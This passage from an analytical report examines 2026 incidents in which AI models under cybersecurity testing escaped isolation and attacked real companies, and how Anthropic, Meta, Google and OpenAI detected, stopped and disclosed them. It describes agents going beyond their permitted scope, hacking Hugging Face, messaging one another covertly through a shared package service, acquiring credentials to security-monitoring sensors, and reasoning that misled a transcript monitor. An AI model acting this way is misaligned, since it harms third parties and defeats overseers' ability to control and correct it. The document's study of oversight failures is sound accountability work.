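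Meta's disclosure was much shorter. On 5 August, after the technology publication The Information broke the story, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. Its spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses, had inadvertently given the model internet access (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Irregular replied that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta did not name the model, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems.

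Meta may well have been right about the cause. Comparing it with Anthropic is also a little unfair, since Anthropic had spent a week on its review and Meta was still investigating. Meta promised a report when it finished, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). But Meta had chosen the contractor and supplied the model, and it did not say in its statement what its own staff had done to check the arrangement.

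Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask who at Meta could approve running a model with reduced safeguards, whether Meta staff had monitored the tests in real time, when they first detected the problem, and whether the teams had followed the company's approval procedures. Meta would be responsible for answering these questions even if the mistake had been entirely Irregular's.

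Google's case was the last to become public, when a newspaper reported it on 18 September. In May, a Gemini model that Irregular was testing had gained access to three real companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. She also said that Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

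Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July, so Meta and Google may have learned of their incidents only because a competitor had looked for such incidents. Google then took about seven weeks to say anything in public.

These cases also show a weakness in using one contractor across the industry. If the same company tests models for three developers, one mistake in its setup can undermine all three results, even though the developers' reports of outside testing sound like separate pieces of evidence.

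The account from Irregular, the contractor, differs from Anthropic's in places. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, in which its engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a real domain. It calls this "human oversight" and adds that the model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and that none of the prompts limited where Claude could look. Irregular may have meant only the incident with the matching name. An outsider cannot settle this without the prompts and the network settings. So far, Anthropic has committed to giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend.

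### What has to be true before a test result counts

A capture-the-flag score is evidence of a model's hacking ability only if the environment was isolated and configured as described. If the model could go online, it might have found help the testers did not intend, and the score would be too high. If a fault made the target unreachable, the score would be too low. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its fictional target.

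An engineer can test part of the claim "the environment was isolated" by checking the network. But a reader of the published score has to rely on someone having tested the right machines before the run. Barrett and colleagues had identified this test-infrastructure gap in Google DeepMind's safety case.

Investigators can still use a transcript from a test with an open connection as evidence about a different question, once they know how the machines were really set up. Anthropic learned things about its models from these seven runs that its planned tests had not revealed. But the open connection undermines conclusions that people drew while they still believed the original description.

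Anthropic later used logs to work out which runs had reached the internet, which outside systems the models had interacted with, what they had done there and whether they had stopped. It could also read the reasoning that the models wrote down. But the logs could not replace a check that nobody had made, and Anthropic read them months after the harm had occurred.

The rest had to be in place before a run began. On 31 August Anthropic published practices that it asks of every organization testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and says it follows them itself:

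- By default the test machine connects to nothing except the model's own interface, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the challenge can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
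- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the run as it happens, ends it if the model goes outside that scope, and alerts a person.

These measures are sensible, and the first would probably have prevented all four incidents. But the list does not require a named person who is responsible for each environment and can refuse to start a run. It also does not set a deadline for a contractor to report an incident to the developer concerned or to other customers using the same setup. A monitor would alert "a human", but the developer might not hear about it the same day.

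Anthropic has since described the practices as requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A contractor that breaks them could presumably lose access to the models, which would seriously hurt a testing business. That helps back the claim of isolation, provided somebody checks that contractors comply. If Anthropic only collected signed commitments, it would again be relying on the contractors' word.

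### Anthropic's judgement of its models

In July, Anthropic came close to the mistaken view that the models behaved well and people let them down. It called the incidents nearer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (one in which a model does not act as its developer intends), reasoning that Claude had been misled about its surroundings and "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones.

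By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now holds that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also regrets using Claude's own statements as the basis for such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The main evidence came from tests in which researchers restarted the models partway through the original transcripts and changed the information they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise.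 It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The internal research model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. In most reruns the model continued, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so their lower rate may not hold on real systems.

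Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, and a contractor's misconfiguration cannot explain those actions because the access was intended.

Better monitoring would not have fully solved the problem either. When Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led that monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

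Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, and says it will not accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models.

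## OpenAI's response when its agents attacked Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident later led Anthropic to search its own records. By the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, its agents had been leaving one another unauthorized messages for ten weeks. OpenAI staff had noticed something wrong at least three times before the alert that led them to stop the tests.

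On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which gives the times of many events to the minute, and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Together they contain enough dates to work out how long each stage of the response took. The stages are detection (a person or a tool notices a problem), escalation (the news reaches people who can act on it), stopping, attribution (working out who or what caused the harm) and reporting.

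The attack happened during runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. As in Anthropic's tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but it let them fetch software packages through a shared service called Artifactory. The agents used this service first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

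### From the first message to disclosure

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time a team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over Artifactory. |
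| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and see that agents are using Artifactory as a message board and a stepping stone into the network. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes Artifactory. Responders open a security incident, find the administrator-level compromise and take the service offline. |
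| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and reports the flaw to the company that makes it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
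| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

The starting date depends on what counts as a first sign. OpenAI's list of events goes back to 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, but the note of 12 May was the first message to other agents. OpenAI's two accounts also give different dates for the repair. In the technical report, the rebuilt service was online early on 6 July, while the timeline in the summary lists the rebuild under 8 July, after the tests had resumed. The earlier date is more likely to be right, since OpenAI also writes in the summary that it restarted the tests on the rebuilt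 service.

The advice of 27 June is missing from both timelines. OpenAI mentions it only once, in the body of the technical report, without saying who gave it or why. That report's timeline lists "key technical events", and a decision to carry on is not one, so the omission may be innocent. Still, the advice of 27 June and the decision to resume on 7 July were the two best chances anyone had to prevent the attack.

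### How long each stage took

| Stage | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First message, 12 May | A team at OpenAI notices, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Escalation | The team notices, about 26 May | Leaders of incident response still unaware of the message board, 5–6 July | More than 40 days |
| Stopping | On-call staff advise that a stop is not required, 27 June | Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July | 22 days |
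| Stopping | Second security alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Attribution | First commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 9 days |
| Reporting | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |

OpenAI told Hugging Face what its agents had done on the same day it found out, and told the public the next day. Disclosure came 70 days after the first message and 24 days after the advice of 27 June, but neither interval measures a delay in reporting. The 70 days cover all five stages, and the 24 days cover stopping, attribution and reporting.

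OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

OpenAI had detected the misconduct that led to the break-in, though. On 27 June its security tool caught the activity and its responders diagnosed it correctly, but they let the run continue. That decision was arguably reasonable, because agents are expected to hack in a hacking test and the activity the responders could see was inside OpenAI's own network. They also apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights the day before, since responders found the evidence for that only on 5 July.

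The decision to resume is harder to defend. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service on its network. It treated this as a software flaw, removed the exposed credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. Nobody had worked out why the agents were behaving this way, and within about a day of the restart they were online again by another route.

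One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call responders had seen it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Better tests of the model could not have fixed this, because OpenAI staff already had the missing facts about the model.

The response on 19 July was much faster, and might have been acceptable against a human intruder. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert had come on a Saturday, and the Artifactory crash on the Independence Day weekend. But in the five and a half hours before anyone began stopping the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also took control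 of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its test challenge three minutes before responders started to shut the test down.

OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. But on 29 July it found another copy from the same family and shut that down too.

Hugging Face helped OpenAI trace the attack to its own agents. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's restructuring, correctly stresses that OpenAI made the discovery only after Hugging Face had gone public.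 However, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from its own network, and its responders would probably have found the link to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had not gone public.

### Warnings from employees

The information that stalled in May and June came from staff who had noticed odd behaviour by chance. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had raised a broader concern months before the incident, writing to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times, which reprinted the article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people report.

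Some employee at any large company will have predicted any given disaster, so a warning that came true is weak evidence by itself. But these two warnings were unusually specific, because they concerned the monitoring of models under test, where OpenAI later admitted a gap. To judge the executives more fairly, we would need to know what other warnings they received in the same months and what they did about them.

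OpenAI had a policy for such cases, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. It forbids retaliation, allows anonymous reports and promises "clear structure and escalation paths". Protection from retaliation makes it safer to send a warning, but it does not give the executive who receives the warning a reason to delay a launch.

### The terms of METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company brought in METR, as Anthropic did, and the AI safety group Redwood Research, but asked them to investigate the agents, not its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the seven questions the investigators agreed on with OpenAI, including which models took part, what their instructions and reasoning were, how they collaborated and whether they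 tried to hide their actions.

The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, after OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in their data. OpenAI eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

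OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, other than a general description of the scope and terms, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They used much of it to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, read transcripts that were too long for three people to read. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

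These limits matter more for judging OpenAI's conduct than the agents'. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, and outsiders can compare those figures with OpenAI's account. But their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public has only OpenAI's account of what the on-call staff knew on 27 June.

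On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some of the missing questions. He requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked why the investigators had received data for such a short period and when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

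Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting independent accountability. That fairly describes the terms, although the investigators thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and for widening their access. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, but a senator's letter does not compel a reply. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a stronger tool, in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

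### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". It then listed changes to its security, training, monitoring and incident handling.

The most concrete of these covers when to stop a model's activity. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation. The monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

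Under the new rule, a run stops by default unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought a stop was required. If the new rule had applied to the 19 July alert and responders had received the alert at once, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders knew the alert was true but misjudged how much it mattered, and the rule helps only if OpenAI has already put that kind of alert in the most severe class. OpenAI is developing a severity scale for this purpose, and it lists unauthorized coordination between agents among the behaviours that should trigger escalation.

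OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve its review monitors, so this is partly a test on behaviours they were adjusted to catch. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

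OpenAI promises clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but it does not name a person or position in either account. Much of the technical report's plan for incident response describes work that is not yet done. OpenAI "will identify" the teams that must respond and is "developing" the triggers for escalation.

The pauses after the incident are better evidence because they delayed OpenAI's own work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and on 26 August was still holding back its largest planned run. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August. The checks may well have been finished by then. But OpenAI's summary had not given a threshold that the run needed to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted it because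 the checks were finished or because people who wanted to keep it paused were overruled.

### The wiki incident and the promise to report

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another episode, in which AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and said that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

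Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI denying that its legal team discouraged an investigation. If Reuters is right about the leaders, OpenAI may already have known about the wiki when it published its two accounts on 26 August, neither of which mentions it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI followed the usual procedure for security incidents after the Hugging Face attack because the attack had security consequences for another company. OpenAI thought the posts on the wiki looked more like a research finding, and said there was no clear standard for reporting those. The Next Web accepts the distinction but notes that OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines. Fortune (2026)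 reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not tell reporters when it had arrived.

The one-day figure for reporting is less impressive when compared with the wiki case. By the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face had already published its own account, gone to the police and found OpenAI's server name in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The owner of a dormant wiki was much less likely to force OpenAI to disclose, and the public learned of that case from outside researchers.

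OpenAI sometimes reports incidents without that kind of pressure. On 24 July a spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a technical report after the company's review, and OpenAI published a detailed one 33 days later. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test.

The effectiveness of a reporting framework depends largely on when its deadline starts to run. The EU code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline was 25 July, and a report on the day of its public disclosure would have met it easily. If OpenAI became aware on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the deadline was 10 July, the day before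 the break-in. A lawyer could argue that a compromise inside OpenAI's own network did not yet count as a serious breach. A company that writes its own framework can settle that question in its own favour. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that on 9 September OpenAI itself went beyond voluntary commitments and asked for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

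### Testing a response plan

OpenAI had a plan for critical safety incidents before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in the same month as the agents' first message, has a section on such incidents, with headings for detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. The document shows that someone thought about these stages, but an outsider would want to see people carry out the plan to learn whether it works.

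A drill is the most direct way to test the people who answer alerts. OpenAI's list of changes includes automated probes that check whether its security controls are working, but no exercises for these people. A good exercise would imitate the events of 27 June rather than those of 19 July. Early on a Sunday, without telling anyone on the rota, the organizers would plant a harmless program in a live evaluation that a senior researcher badly wanted to finish. The program would behave like an agent exploring the network. The organizers would then measure how long it took for someone to notice, for the news to reach a person with authority, and for the run to stop. Kasneci and Kasneci's idea of planting errors for human reviewers to catch works on the same principle.

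Records of real stops are more convincing than drills because the stakes were real. As with Google DeepMind's release decisions, the records would need to show who objected and how long each decision took. They should also include stops that turned out to be unnecessary. A company with no false alarms on record probably waits until it is sure before stopping, and on 27 June that was too late. The chair of OpenAI's board safety committee has testified that there were two formal requests to delay a model, but delaying a release is a different decision from halting a test at the weekend.

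Response times are worth publishing for each stage, with the slowest case next to the typical one. A single average for the summer of 2026 would mix one day for reporting with more than 40 days for escalation, and the damage was done during the slow stage. The company also has to say when it starts timing each stage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes "after concerning activity is surfaced", so the time an agent spends misbehaving before a monitor detects it isn't counted.

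Even if responders pass 20 drills in a row, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, by the same formula used for tests without a failure. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure. No company will run that many surprise drills before its staff, tools and models have all changed.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Those figures also apply only if the next incident is like the drills. OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Part of the trouble in June and July was that the agents' behaviour did not fit the company's existing categories for safety and security incidents. The new triggers cover the behaviour that OpenAI now knows about, so a new kind of failure could again leave an on-call engineer looking at something strange with no rule for treating it as urgent.

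A monitor that would have caught the July agents could also miss later models if their written reasoning shows less of what they are doing. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model on 3 September. Agents can interfere with the response too. On 19 July they had credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they used these credentials to blind the tool, but a later model might.

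A company's safety record also depends on the people who produced it. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. In August, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated assessment, recorded that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks. Reorganizing a safety team does not always weaken safety work, and its members may do the same work elsewhere in the company. But someone who trusted OpenAI because of how that team had handled earlier problems would need new grounds for that trust.

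Launch pressure is the hardest condition to reproduce in a drill. Pausing a test during a drill delays work by an hour or two, and everyone soon learns that it was a drill, whereas pausing one in the last week before a launch may delay the release. The executives whom the two employees warned had reportedly already said that the release mattered more. OpenAI could make its 30-minute rule more credible by naming the position responsible for it and by reporting every severe alert after which responders did not pause, with the reason. The on-call engineer could then cite these requirements when a senior colleague asks for one more hour.

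## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. The committee is a small group of directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. OpenAI has not named the person who can stop a dangerous test.

### The 2025 restructuring

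OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, benefits all of humanity. It set up a for-profit business in 2019 and later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, ran his own investigation.

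OpenAI then changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the Foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. Neither attorney general objected to the revised plan, and each obtained commitments in return.

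The coalition Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring. In its *November update*, it called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, mainly because of the safety provisions. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business and so keeps the mission at the center.

OpenAI made its commitments to California in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require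 the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI has backed these promises to some extent. It cannot end the memorandum without Bonta's consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it, and Bonta's office says it relied solely on information from OpenAI.

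Besides legal powers, the committee needs four things to be an accountable owner. It has to hear about a problem before the decision, have people who can assess it, be independent of those who want the release, and be willing to refuse.

### Formal authority

The committee's strongest power is that it can now stop a release. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is now barred from sitting on the company's board.

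It is less clear which decisions the committee can block. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no release to halt. Pausing the tests would presumably count as a way of reducing risk, and the committee's remit covers model development, but the memorandum does not mention tests.

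The mission-only rule is even harder to check, because a director who wants to launch a model can argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. The rule binds directors, but the advice on 27 June that the run could continue came from on-call staff. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule, largely because of the Hugging Face incident. That rating seems premature, since nothing public shows that any director took part in the decisions that led to the attack, let alone put profit first.

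### Timely information

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about safety and security.

The memorandum entitles Kolter only to what the company's board gets, so it gives him no right to hear about an incident that executives do not report to the board. Even the leaders of incident response did not learn about the agents' message board for weeks, so the directors probably did not learn about it any sooner. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

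California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". He has since sued both the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the public would learn a good deal about the committee by knowing how many of those cases it heard about, and how soon.

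The attorney general's own sources of information do not fill this gap. Senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. But the memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to stop the release of a dangerous model.

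### Staff

The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs. To judge whether a model is safe to release, they would have to read test results, question the people who ran the tests and sometimes ask for new tests, probably within days and while the company is waiting to launch.

The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive.

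The agreement covering this support is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, makes this less likely. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, he indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the company to do the safety research, but a committee that relies entirely on the company's researchers has to ask them to find fault with their employer's launch.

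The OpenAI Foundation can afford to hire analysts. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a December New York Times report that the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion. Twenty analysts at a million dollars a year each would cost about 0.01% of that annually.

### Independence from the company

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The memorandum required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

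*OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may be a public relations move. The timing may have been convenient, but a company that wanted a quiet committee would probably not have chosen Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

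Still, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also govern the company they are supposed to oversee. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them to replace one of the company's directors, for instance. The committee's authority also comes from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, which could presumably narrow it. OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general first, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance. It does require at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to some other changes, such as a change to the company's mission.

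Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, run banks that are OpenAI customers. Even if Christiano and the other four directors have no such ties, they are one vote short of a majority.

Sharing directors matters less where the mission-only rule applies, because both boards then have the same legal duty. But the rule only helps if directors recognize that a decision is about safety, and a chief executive can easily describe a launch date as a commercial matter. The memorandum also requires directors who sit on both boards to receive annual training on their duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

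The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's releases. Presumably most of its $167 billion is OpenAI stock, so a committee that halts an important release may shrink the endowment of the charity it serves. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a news organization, asked for details of how the company would protect the Foundation's independence.

### A record of use

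Soon after the deal, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The following May, Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

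Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers, and anyone at OpenAI who knew otherwise could have contradicted him. Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging but notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee used those powers. The two requests could have come at any time since 2024, including before the restructuring. We also don't know how many releases the committee reviewed or how long any delays lasted.

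The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee enough to accept its decisions without argument, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to them.

OpenAI's first annual report could settle some of this. The memorandum requires fully public reports, at least once a year, that demonstrate progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so a lawyer could argue that a report on the first year need not appear as soon as the year ends. The memorandum also does not require the report to mention the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee stopped or delayed a model, what resources it has, and how it learned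 of the incidents leading up to the Hugging Face attack.

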